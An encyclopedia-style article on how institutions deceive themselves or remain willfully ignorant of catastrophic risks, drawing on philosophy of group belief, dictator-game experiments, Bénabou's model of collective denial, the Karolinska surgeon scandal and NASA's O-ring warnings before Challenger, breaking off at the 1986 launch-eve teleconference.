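# Collective self-deception and willful ignorance in institutions facing catastrophic risk

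## Can an institution deceive itself?

Collective self-deception is self-deception that the members of a group share and sustain, or that belongs to the group itself. Self-deception means holding a belief against strong evidence because one wants it to be true. Willful ignorance, a related idea, means not learning something one could learn because one prefers not to know it. Philosophers, sociologists and economists use both ideas to explain how an organisation with competent staff and access to the facts can fail to see a grave danger. Their examples include the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the tobacco industry's statements about lung cancer and the belief that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Companies that build artificial intelligence, and the governments that oversee them, now face the same suspicion.

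Self-deception in an institution is easy to suspect but hard to prove, because quite different failures look alike from outside. *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an invented case. A drug company sells an opioid in a slow-release pill. At a press conference, the company's spokeswoman is asked whether the pill is still safe if its coating is crushed. She does not know, has no time to ask, and guesses that it is. Most of the board believe it is unsafe, because confidential tests have shown that crushing the coating destroys the slow release and raises the risk of overdose and addiction.

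The audience hears only a company spokeswoman's false statement about a dangerous pill, which could have several explanations. If the board told her to say it, the company lied. If the directors had the test results but convinced themselves that the tests were botched, because the firm depends on the pill for its income, they deceived themselves. If they suspected trouble and for that reason never ordered the tests, they were willfully ignorant. If nobody thought to test a crushed pill, though any careful manufacturer would have done so, the company was negligent. If the company tested with the best methods of the day and those methods missed the effect, it made an honest error.

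A liar knows the truth and hides it. Self-deceivers have evidence of the truth but do not believe it, while the willfully ignorant also lack the belief but have made sure not to get the evidence. Negligence is a failure to take the care that the situation demanded, and it does not require a wish to remain ignorant. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, distinguishes self-deception from plain error by saying that the self-deceiver's false belief does not come merely from stupidity or missing information. His example is a businesswoman who sees the signs that her firm is failing, insists that things are picking up, and takes out a loan.

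These categories can overlap, and an institution can move from one to another. A board that avoids a test out of fear may have directors five years later who sincerely say that there is no evidence of harm.

### Being fooled by one's own plan

Taken literally, self-deception looks impossible. When one person deceives another, the deceiver knows the truth and intends the victim to believe something else. If the deceiver and the victim are the same person, two puzzles follow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) calls the static and dynamic paradoxes. The static paradox is that self-deceivers would have to believe a thing and its opposite at the same time, in full awareness. The dynamic paradox is that a plan to deceive someone works only as long as the victim does not see through it, but self-deceivers would know the plan because they made it.

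Intentionalists accept that people deceive themselves intentionally, and they avoid the paradoxes by dividing the person, either over time or within the mind. In an example of division over time, an official who has broken the law destroys the records, writes false diary entries and counts on her poor memory. When investigators arrive a year later, she reads the diary and sincerely believes that she had no part in the crime. In a divided mind, one part keeps the truth from another. David Pears gave the deceiving part its own centre of agency, while Donald Davidson required only a boundary between conflicting attitudes. Critics reply that most self-deception happens faster than the official's, and that a divided mind is an elaborate explanation for something so common.

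On the motivational view, a wish, fear or anxiety skews how a person handles evidence and so produces a false belief that no one planned or intended. In Alfred Mele's version, the best known, a person can deceive herself without ever having believed the truth. She enters self-deception if she acquires a false belief, her motives biased her treatment of the relevant data, that biased treatment caused the belief in a normal way, and the data she had supported the opposite more strongly. In 2012, after criticism, Mele added two conditions: she consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the belief is false, and she reached it by reasoning she wrongly takes to be sound.

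José Luis Bermúdez objected that strong wishes often don't distort our judgment, so a theory must explain why they sometimes do. Mele replied that people test a hypothesis with an eye to which error would hurt them more, and demand more proof before risking that error. This idea applies to organisations better than the divided mind does. If a false alarm would make a project manager miss a deadline, while a missed alarm would harm strangers some years later, he will tend to ask for more proof of danger than of safety, and he may never notice the difference. Investigators can seldom show that anyone planned to be fooled, but they can often show where the evidence pointed and which conclusion the incentives favoured.

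### Members who keep one another's belief alive

The static paradox almost vanishes for groups. An agency can treat a hazard as real in one office and imaginary in another without anybody holding contradictory beliefs, because different people work in each. *Reality check* (2020), an essay on the political philosopher Anna Elisabetta Galeotti's book *Political Self-Deception* (2018), makes this point and then raises the difficulty that follows from it, which is explaining who or what is self-deceived when we say that an administration was.

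On the cautious, summative answer, "the company deceived itself" means that most of its people, or most of those who mattered, each held a motivated false belief. William Ruddick described the smallest case, which he called joint self-deception. A woman with cancer believes against the evidence that she will recover. Her friend, who shares her fear, comes to the same belief in the same way, and each takes comfort from the other's confidence.

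Shared motives are not enough to make self-deception social. Roy Dings argues that people with the same wish may be deceiving themselves separately. It becomes social when each person uses the others as a means of self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who would like climate change to be a minor problem. Most of her acquaintances think it is, but their agreement alone does not make her self-deception social. Then an environmental science class presents her with evidence she cannot dismiss on her own, and she seeks out like-minded people to help her avoid it, because otherwise she would have to change her mind.

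If a group is the whole cause of a member's belief, or filters her surroundings so thoroughly that contrary evidence no longer reaches her, she is mistaken or misled rather than self-deceived. In a large organisation, for example, a new engineer who has only ever read reassuring summaries is a victim of this filtering, and the manager who edits the summaries may be responsible for it.

### A belief that no member holds

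On the non-summative view, the group itself holds the belief, which can differ from its members' beliefs. Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to believing it as a body. A corporate board might commit itself to whatever the chief executive recommends, even if some directors privately disagree; as directors, they will speak and act on the official view. *Group belief*, a short essay on Oxford University Press's blog, gives another example. A philosophy department agrees that Jane Smith is the best remaining applicant for its graduate programme, although each member thinks only that she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. The department still recruits her, defends her and calls her the best, and the simplest explanation seems to be that the department believes she is.

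Ordinary majority voting is enough to open such a gap, even when nobody is pretending, as List and Pettit (2002) showed with a committee of three in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. The employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is right if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

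| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each worker's views are consistent, and every worker opposes the sacrifice. Yet each premise passes by two votes to one, and the three premises together entail that the workers should make the sacrifice. If the chair takes a show of hands on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results, the group adopts a conclusion that all its members reject. This happens because a different worker rejects each premise, so no one accepts all three. With only two premises, one worker would still accept both. List and Pettit take their example of the two-premise version from the law: a court of three judges finds by majority that a contract existed, and by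 majority that the defendant broke its terms, while two of the three judges think him not liable.

More sophisticated voting rules do not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that whenever a group judges two separate propositions, their conjunction and the denial of that conjunction, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any set of rational individual judgments, weigh all members equally, apply the same rule to every proposition, and always produce a collective view that is complete, consistent and logically closed.

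Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that, in practice, groups that want to be taken seriously stop following the majority on every point and bind themselves to their own earlier judgments, which is why he says they have minds of their own. He adds that the votes need not happen on one day. A safety board might record in January that the seals are adequate, in March that the pressure margin is wide enough and in June that the operators can handle a leak. By July, the board's own minutes would commit it to the view that the plant is safe to run, even though it may be that no member has ever thought so.

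So far the inconsistency is a matter of logic and involves no deception, but a motive can influence how the group resolves it. The three workers could accept the sacrifice, or they could keep their pay and reject one of the premises. List and Pettit point out that there is no logical reason to prefer either course. A group that does not want to pay for safety can therefore avoid doing so in a respectable-looking way, by reopening the question of whether the danger was serious.

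Galeotti's account shows how a group could complete the process of self-deception even though no single member does. She identifies three elements: a wish for some policy, anxiety about evidence against it, and a biased search for evidence in its favour. In a government, different people can contribute different elements. The leader's career depends on the policy. An adviser eager to please finds material that supports it. The adviser and everyone else in the room take the leader's warm reception as further confirmation, and the doubters fall silent because the others seem so sure. Galeotti interprets the supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq this way. Robert Trivers had earlier offered a similar interpretation of NASA and the shuttle's O-rings.

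More mundane mechanisms may also be enough for an institution to deceive itself. Zsámboki's master's thesis, *Organisational self-deception* (2024), imagines a communications department that reports only good results, as is normal for such departments, and an annual performance review that uses those reports as its data. *Institutional self-deception*, a thesis from Rhodes University, argues that if the problem is at the level of the institution, solving it requires changing the institution's structure and procedures, not just replacing its people.

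Galeotti proposes independent umpires, people with no stake in the plan who check the group's reasoning as it goes along. *Reality check* raises two objections. First, how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, and even a dispassionate umpire has to bring values to that judgment. Second, it might work better to put people with opposed wishes in the same room, so that one side's bias exposes the other's. The essay also warns against hindsight. Everybody now sees what Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, could not see in 2003, but it is hard to name the day on which holding on to the theory became irrational. Anyone who accuses an institution of self-deception has to explain when its belief became irrational.

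### Lackey's objection: the company that cannot lie

On the joint acceptance account, a group believes whatever its members jointly accept, so it can choose its beliefs. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks this refutes the account. Her example, lightly fictionalised from the history of Philip Morris, is a tobacco company whose directors all know that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position is that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and they put this in the advertising. On the joint acceptance account, the company now believes that smoking is safe. Since lying requires stating what one believes to be false, the account absurdly implies that the company is not lying, even though this is about as clear a corporate lie as anyone could construct.

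*When Do Groups Know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a tobacco company whose members all know the science and think it gives the company reason to print warning labels. For financial and legal reasons, none of them will accept this as the company's position. If what a group's members jointly accept determines what the group has reason to believe, a company can stay ignorant of something its entire staff knows by never adopting it.

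Lackey's own account bases a group's beliefs on those of its members. According to Dunn's review of her 2021 book, *The Epistemology of Groups*, she holds that a group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members, the ones whose decisions count, believe it and their combined reasons do not conflict. On this account, the tobacco company believes that smoking kills because its directors do, so its advertisements are lies.

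Defenders of group minds can add a condition to joint commitment, for instance that the members must sincerely think their procedure is likely to reach the truth. The tobacco board, which chose its position for the money, fails that test. Dunn accepts Lackey's objection to joint acceptance but denies that it applies to the kind of group that List and Pettit describe. Suppose that a company's charter fixes the rule for combining judgments, and that the rule is applied to the members' actual opinions. The company may then end up with a belief that none of them holds, but it cannot choose that belief for its convenience. On the summative side, another work titled *Group Belief* argues that the supposed beliefs that no member shares are only positions that a group accepts and acts on, not beliefs.

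Lackey's view also has a gap. Suppose that one executive in Hyska's drug company arranges for the spokeswoman to know nothing and for the board to hear of her statement afterwards. Few if any of the directors intended to deceive, so on many accounts of group intention the company did not lie, even though the executive arranged this ignorance in order to deceive. Hyska also notices that, on Lackey's view, a group can be wrong about its own beliefs. All the directors may have read the damning tests while each assumes that the others have not, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The board then believes that the pill is dangerous, but also believes that it believes the pill is safe. Hyska concludes that a group could lie to itself, at least about what it thinks, because its beliefs, statements and intentions can belong to different people.

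Lackey's objection seems decisive against treating an official position as a belief. A press release or board resolution is therefore evidence of what an institution was prepared to say, and the beliefs of the people in charge need separate proof. Dunn's reply leaves room for an organisation whose procedures led it to a conclusion that its members doubted, but showing that this happened would require evidence of the procedure.

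### Ignorance as an asset

Much institutional blindness involves no false belief. The sociologist Linsey McGoey uses the term "strategic ignorance" for ignorance that an organisation maintains because it is useful. Van Portfliet and Fanchini (2023), in *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations*, quote her 2012 definition, which covers "practices of obfuscation and deliberate insulation from unsettling information" and the use of unknowns to command resources, deny liability after a disaster and assert expert control. Denying liability matters most for catastrophic risk, because an organisation that does not know of a hazard usually has no duty to report it, fix it or stop the activity. Courts address the crudest versions of strategic ignorance through the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats certain deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it.

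McGoey's definition covers both hiding information from others and avoiding it oneself. An investigator needs to distinguish the two, since a firm that conceals a study has read it. Van Portfliet and Fanchini add that an organisation may suffer some embarrassment when an old secret comes out, but when strategic ignorance is exposed, the activity it protected may have to stop. People inside therefore have good reason not to discuss the ignorance while it lasts, and most of the evidence surfaces late.

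The word "strategic" can also be too strong, since it implies that someone planned the ignorance. Bovensiepen and Pelkmans (2020), in *Dynamics of Willful Blindness*, argue that writers on the subject tend to credit governments and corporations with coordinated, rational, long-term plans, while explaining the ignorance of ordinary people by habit and circumstance. They prefer a spectrum that runs from calculated avoidance to blindness so routine that nobody decides on it. One of their examples is Dinah Rajak's study of oil companies, in which sustainability managers who sincerely worry about their grandchildren's future come to accept the short-term market as the only reality.

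In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives a reason to expect self-serving belief when the harm falls on people not yet born. He points out that the present generation gets the benefits of delaying action on climate change and passes most of the burden to later generations, who cannot vote, sue or argue back. Each generation faces the same temptation in turn. Gardiner argues that this makes people prone to what he calls moral corruption, in which they bend their moral reasoning in their own favour through complacency, selective attention or unreasonable doubt. His argument does not show that any particular institution has done this, and a dispute about a distant harm may be honest, since the evidence about such harms is often poor.

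### Five questions for every case

An accusation of self-deception or willful ignorance is worth making only if facts could defeat it. Five questions bring out the facts that matter.

1. What evidence was within reach at the time? If no available test or record would have revealed the danger, the institution made an honest error or worked with immature science. Knowledge that arrived later does not count.
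2. Who held it? A warning in the hands of one engineer, of a contractor or of the chief executive supports very different conclusions, and sometimes the pieces lay with people who never met.
3. Who gained from its absence? Without a motive there may still be negligence, but there is neither self-deception nor willful ignorance. A motive alone proves little, because nearly every institution would save money by not looking.
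4. What act kept it away? Someone may have cancelled a study, narrowed a test, rewritten a summary or told a lawyer to keep a copy off the file. Where no such act turns up, cost, habit or real disagreement among experts may explain the gap just as well.
5. What did the leaders believe? If they knew, they lied or concealed. If they were sincere in the face of strong evidence, they may have deceived themselves, and if they suspected and chose not to find out, the ignorance was willful. Minutes, private messages and testimony are the usual sources, and this is the question on which the record most often gives out.

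## Why people and groups choose not to know: experiments and a model

A company's files seldom show whether its managers avoided a fact or never came across it. The two are easier to separate in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls what participants can learn and what it costs them. In such experiments, economists have found that many people turn down free information when it might oblige them to be generous. Whole organisations are too large to study in a laboratory, and the most detailed account of how their members come to ignore bad news together is a mathematical model.

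### The dictator who doesn't look

The best-known experiment on willful ignorance appears in Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). It used the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how much money both players get, and the other, the receiver, has no say. Dictators chose between option A, which paid them $6 and the receiver $1, and option B, which paid each player $5. The pairs played only once and dictators never learned who the receiver was, yet 74% of them chose B, the fair option, according to Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013).

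Other dictators could see their own payoffs but not the receiver's, which came in two equally likely versions.

| | Dictator gets | Receiver gets, if interests conflict | Receiver gets, if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

A dictator could click a button for free to find out which version applied. According to Spiekermann, 44% did not click, and 86% of those chose A. When the players' interests conflicted, the share of fair choices fell to 37%, half the share when dictators knew the payoffs from the start.

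A dictator who wanted the receiver to do well had good reason to click, since only then could he tell whether giving up a dollar would help. If he didn't look, the receiver got $3 on average under either option, so choosing B meant giving up a dollar without raising that average. Selfishness is therefore easy to defend once a person has declined to look, but the decision not to look is harder to defend. Of the dictators who clicked and found a conflict, 75% chose B, giving up a dollar to help the receiver.

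Dictators may have innocent reasons for not clicking. A click takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge harm from inaction less severely than harm from action. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment on the original study, removed these differences by making dictators open one of two folders. One was labelled as revealing the receiver's payoffs and the other as not revealing them, and the experimenters could not tell who had opened which. Of the dictators, 53% chose the folder that kept them ignorant, and all who did so took the selfish option. One receiver, asked to guess why, wrote that the dictators wanted "to remain blind to what they are doing to the other person". Only 27 of the 54 students were dictators, so the percentages are rough, but effort and delay do not explain the result.

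*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled the experiments that use variations of this design, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. It found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others, and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points. This confirms the effect, but the average fall is less than half of what Dana, Weber and Kuang found.

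### Self-image, or a lenient rule

Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele explain this behaviour by self-image. On their account, people judge their own character partly by what they do. A dictator who knows that A will hurt the receiver and takes it anyway learns something unpleasant about himself, whereas one who takes A without looking can keep thinking he would have been fair. Vu also thinks threats to self-image encourage willful ignorance. She suggests that people might be more willing to look under less moral pressure, but says researchers still need to test this systematically.

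Spiekermann and Weiss have proposed a different explanation. Some dictators may sincerely think that fairness demands a sacrifice only when it is certain to help. If so, they are following a rule that gives them a reason to stay uncertain, and they need not deceive themselves about their character to do it. The same can happen in an institution. If managers must act only once someone has proved a hazard, they can avoid having to act by avoiding the proof, even if they all apply the rule in good faith.

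An experiment by James Konow, which Spiekermann also describes, comes closer to self-deception. Participants each folded ten letters, but Konow credited some with more money per letter and told them plainly that the difference was arbitrary. Dictators, who always had the higher rate, then divided the money they and a receiver had earned, keeping 59% on average. Next they divided money between two strangers, one with the dictator's rate and one with the receiver's. Although the dictators now had nothing to gain, on average they still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. People in a control group, who had never had a stake, split the money equally. The dictators seem to have convinced themselves of a standard that favored them and kept applying it when they no longer benefited. Spiekermann concedes that they may simply have identified with the stranger in their own position.

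### Two dictators, and what the games leave out

One part of the 2007 study, described in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), involved something like a small group. Two dictators each chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a third person, and $5 for each of the three. The selfish division went ahead only if both chose it, so either could block it. Yet each was much more likely to choose the selfish option than a dictator deciding alone. This suggests that people behave worse when nobody can single them out for blame, which is the usual situation on a committee. The result does not show willful ignorance, because the dictators could see all the payoffs.

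These games are very different from a company or a ministry. The players risk a few dollars, do not know each other and have no boss. The information already exists and costs nothing, whereas in an institution somebody has to propose a study, pay for it and pass the results up through people whose careers may depend on what it finds. A dictator who doesn't click also knows that he doesn't know, so we can learn little from the game about people who have seen the evidence and stopped believing it. Spiekermann points out that biased beliefs are much easier to keep when all of one's peers share them, but players in the standard game have no peers.

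### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of how capable people ignore warnings together. In 1972 he examined American government decisions, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He found a cluster of symptoms in those that ended in disaster, which he called groupthink. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, lists eight symptoms. Group members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, stereotype outsiders and explain away bad news together. They also put pressure on dissenters, censor their own doubts and imagine that everyone agrees, and some act as "mindguards", who shield the rest from unwelcome information.

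Later researchers criticised Janis's reading of these episodes. His list also doesn't explain why one close-knit group ignores a warning that another would take seriously. Roland Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, suggests that the difference depends on how much members stand to lose from one another's mistakes. In his model, people may end up in what he calls collective denial, in which each member ignores bad news because the others do, even if there is no bullying, secret information or taste for conformity.

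He starts from the premise that people handle good and bad news about themselves differently. In experiments he cites, participants learned over several rounds how they ranked on an intelligence test. They adjusted their opinion of themselves too little after bad news, and a significant fraction paid money not to learn their exact score. Both effects disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that the ranks reflected nothing about the person.

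### How denial spreads

The model describes people engaged in a joint project, such as a business plan or a military strategy, and it has three stages.

1. Everyone receives the same signal. With probability q the news is good, and the project's expected value is θH, which is positive. Otherwise the news is bad and the value is θL, which may be negative. Each member either accepts bad news or puts it out of mind, and the effort of doing so may have a cost of its own, m.
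2. Each member decides whether to work on the project, at a cost c. After bad news, members who have accepted it stop and members in denial carry on. Meanwhile all of them live with their expectations, and s measures how much they enjoy hope and suffer from dread.
3. The results arrive. A share α of each member's result depends on his own work and the remaining 1−α on the average work of the others. A high 1−α means that each person's fate is largely in other people's hands.

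A member who denies bad news is more hopeful while he waits for the outcome, but he ends up worse off because he has spent effort on a project he should have dropped. Whether denial is worthwhile for him depends on what the others do. Suppose that θL is positive, so that the project still does the group some good after bad news, although a member acting for himself would no longer work on it. Colleagues who ignore the news and keep working then improve his prospects, which makes the facts easier for him to face. Bénabou's example is a bank whose employees go on making ordinary mortgage loans in a mild recession. In such a group, one member's denial makes another more realistic, so denial fades.

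If θL is negative, carrying on does damage, and every colleague in denial adds to it. This makes the truth more frightening to admit, so denial becomes contagious. Bénabou calls this principle "Mutually Assured Delusion".

This example uses invented numbers: q = 0.9, θH = 1, θL = −1, c = 0.3, s = 0.7 and α = 0.5. Denial carries no direct penalty (m = 0), members give future results full weight (the discount factor δ is 1), and the news is bad. The table breaks down one member's payoff from each response, first in a group and then alone, where α = 1.

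| What the others do | What the member does | Cost of work | Hope or dread | Final result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Accepts the news | 0 | −0.35 | −0.50 | −0.85 |
| Deny | Denies it | −0.30 | +0.56 | −1.00 | −0.74 |
| Accept | Accepts the news | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept | Denies it | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| No others | Accepts the news | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No others | Denies it | −0.30 | +0.70 | −1.00 | −0.60 |

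When the others are in denial, a lone realist cannot stop the project. He suffers the half of the damage that they cause, and he dreads it beforehand. If he joins them, he doubles his final loss and wastes 0.30 on work, but he feels hope instead of dread and comes out 0.11 ahead. His hope is a little muted because someone who habitually ignores bad news has reason to distrust his own optimism. He therefore expects only the average project, worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and multiplying by s gives his hope a value of 0.56.

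When the others are realists, all work stops and there is nothing to dread. A member who switched to denial would lose 0.10. He would lose 0.60 if he worked alone, so none of these people would deceive themselves outside a group. The same group, given the same warning, can settle into either realism or denial, and in either state no member gains by switching alone.

Two stable outcomes are possible when

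(1−q)(θH−θL) < (1−α)(−θL).

The right-hand side is the harm each member suffers from the others' mistakes. Here it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while the left-hand side is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Even then, both outcomes are stable only when the attachment to hope, s, is moderate, between about 0.62 and 0.8 in this example. Below that range everyone faces the facts, and above it everyone denies them.

The left-hand side gets smaller as bad news gets rarer. Bénabou concludes that collective denial is most likely among people who cannot easily leave and in ventures that usually pay off but carry a small chance of disaster, such as those built on new and complex technology. He adds that a founder's optimism may greatly help a young company, because little is at stake and enthusiasm helps everyone, but may become dangerous when the company takes on projects that could ruin it.

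### When the news gets worse

A sufficiently terrible warning can wake people up. If θL falls from −1 to −2 in the example, a member's own continued work does twice as much damage, and hope no longer makes up for it. A member who joins the others in denial then ends up 0.11 worse off than a realist instead of 0.11 better off, so denial is no longer stable.

Worse news can also have the opposite effect when members depend heavily on one another. A member's own work then makes little difference to his fate, so worse news mostly increases his dread of what the others will do. For example, suppose α = 0.2, c = 0.1, s = 0.36 and the cost of denial m = 0.3, with the other parameters unchanged. With θL at −1, joining a group in denial would leave a member 0.02 worse off, and realism is the only stable outcome. With θL at −2, joining would leave him 0.03 better off, and denial becomes stable too.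 A group that would have faced up to a moderate loss may therefore deny a catastrophic one. In the model this happens only if m is above zero, and the margins in this example are thin, so it is better treated as a possibility than as a forecast.

### Leaders and dissenters

In a hierarchy, most of the harm from false optimism falls on people below the person who holds it. Workers may lose their jobs if a manager ignores bad news, but a manager loses little if the workers try harder than the facts warrant. The manager's response to bad news therefore strongly affects what the workers can bear to know, while their attitude has little effect on the manager's. Bénabou shows that if this imbalance is large enough, the workers adopt the manager's realism or denial.

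The workers come to share the belief rather than feigning it to flatter the boss. Bénabou looks for evidence of sincerity in what people do with their own money. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock, and most never sold, although they could have at nearly any time. He also cites a study in which managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble. People who only pretended to believe in the boom would probably have protected themselves. Loyalty or inertia could also explain some of the Enron figure, but they hardly explain the managers' house purchases.

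A group in contagious denial is worse off even when the news is good. In the worked example, each member is 0.74 worse off after bad news than a member of a realistic group, and 0.14 worse off after good news. The loss after good news arises because people who would have suppressed a warning can never be sure that there wasn't one. The average loss is 0.20, so all members would choose realism if they could choose before any news arrived.

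Once people have ignored a warning and put in the work, they no longer want to hear it. A colleague who repeats the warning can't save them the effort and would only take away their hope, so they refuse to listen or try to silence him. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. He thinks this reversal explains why organisations and states commit in advance to protecting whistleblowers, appointing devil's advocates and allowing a free press. People gain less by suppressing bad news if they expect it to resurface whatever they do.

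In Bénabou's second version of the model, which covers willful ignorance, members choose whether to receive a warning, whereas in the first they received it and suppressed it. They now have perfect memories but dislike learning their fate early. A member whose colleagues stay ignorant faces larger risks, because they may continue when they should stop. That makes finding out more frightening, so he may also prefer not to know, even though he is then more likely to make the same mistake. As in the first version, the group can settle with either everyone informed or nobody informed.

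### How far the model reaches

In Bénabou's model, every member of the group receives the same warning. He designed it this way to show that denial can spread even when nobody has to guess what others know. But in many organisations only one engineer or department has the warning, and it may go no further for reasons unrelated to hope or dread.

The model also assumes that members suffer from one another's mistakes. If the harm falls on customers, neighbours or people not yet born, members have little to dread and this kind of contagion does not start, though ordinary self-interest, including the incentives that liability creates, could still keep them from finding out about the risk. The model therefore fits a crew, or a bank whose employees own shares in it, better than a company whose product kills strangers decades later.

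Bénabou wrote in 2013 that no one had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm or a market. He relied on experiments with individuals, case studies, and official inquiries, including the one into the loss of NASA's shuttle Columbia. These cases were investigated because they ended badly, so they don't show how many groups with the same incentives faced the facts.

### Five years of warnings at Karolinska

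Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022) study organisations from the inside. In *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, they treat willful ignorance as a matter of degree, as Bovensiepen and Pelkmans do, rather than as a choice between accepting and denying a signal. They separate a person's wish to know from how knowable the matter is, and they think both can shift as people talk. A manager may start out curious, hear from colleagues that the question is not her job or that asking it would hurt her career, and gradually lose interest.

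The paper by Alvesson and colleagues is mostly conceptual, but it draws on Schaefer's 2019 study of managers who launched innovation programmes and then avoided finding out whether the programmes had worked, in order to protect their self-esteem and avoid complications. Alvesson and colleagues note that doctors, lawyers and accountants have professional codes that govern their core work, but that most people in organisations have no clear boundaries for what they ought to know. This makes it hard to say when someone who fails to ask has neglected a duty.

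*Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work* (Essén and Alvesson, 2026) reconstructs a case with much higher stakes, using interviews and 5,793 pages of documents. In November 2010 the Karolinska Institute, a leading Swedish medical university, and its adjoining hospital recruited the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini. He replaced patients' windpipes with plastic tubes, and early press releases presented the operations as breakthroughs. From 2010 to 2015, a small but growing number of critics warned of possible scientific and clinical malpractice. They included people who had worked with him before and Karolinska employees, later joined by an outside reviewer and public agencies. Their warnings reached managers at five levels, who officially stood by Macchiarini until journalists took up the story in 2016. Karolinska fired him that year.

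Essén and Alvesson asked how people can keep dismissing warnings that change and grow more insistent. They argue that the managers "juggled" ambiguity. The managers treated questions about people, such as how able someone was or whose responsibility the matter was, as settled, but treated questions about the facts and the consequences of acting as hopelessly unclear. A manager could then feel sure that the surgeon was competent, that the complaint was someone else's responsibility, and that nobody could establish whether it was true. As new warnings came in, the managers adjusted their reasons, and more layers of the organisation came to accept those reasons.

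Essén and Alvesson chose the case because it was extreme, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. They also began their interviews in 2021, years after the scandal, when anyone involved had good reason to remember the facts as unclear. Some of the uncertainty may have been real, since it takes time to judge an experimental operation, but that explanation becomes less plausible with each year and each independent critic.

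The managers sought some information and avoided the rest, and even partial enquiries helped them justify going no further. An investigator who asked only whether anyone at Karolinska had looked into the warnings would have found that someone had.

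## NASA before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

NASA lost two space shuttles, each with a crew of seven: Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003. Each time, a component had been failing in small ways for years, and engineers voiced concern shortly before the loss. Two official inquiries then published the memos, e-mails and testimony, so the record of who knew what is unusually clear.

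Morton Thiokol built the two solid-fuel boosters that lifted the shuttle off the pad, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. The boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) attributes the breakup to the destruction of the seals in one joint of the right booster.

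### Nine years of O-ring trouble

In 1977 Thiokol pressurized a booster case with water to about one and a half times its firing pressure. The designers had calculated that pressure would close the joints, but it opened them. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems and planned no further tests of the gap. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. In the first, he warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

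On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring by 0.053 inches. Managers did not mention this at the readiness review for the third flight, and the Marshall Space Flight Center did not enter it in its system for tracking problems. In 1984, after more damage, Marshall argued that flights could continue. It calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and in a test a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed. That left a margin of about 5%, although later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches cut away. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, when the latest model predicted at most 0.070. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until everyone agreed that the problem was under control. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row.

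After a launch at 53°F in January 1985, the coldest so far, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis for the next readiness review and noted that low temperature made leaks more likely. By the time the matter reached NASA headquarters, the analysis had been reduced to a single chart with no mention of temperature. That August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a full list of earlier O-ring damage, but advised that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a fix.

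The remedy came slowly, and in October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report about the repair team with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked Marshall to mark the O-ring problem as closed, although nobody had solved it. When the Commission's chairman asked the engineer Brian Russell why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had meant to keep the problem open and that staff had mistakenly recorded it as closed. Either way, the papers for Challenger's readiness review omitted the constraint.

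### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at lift-off. Ebeling gathered Thiokol's engineers, and that evening they telephoned Marshall's managers with their concerns. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to seal a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later compared it to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

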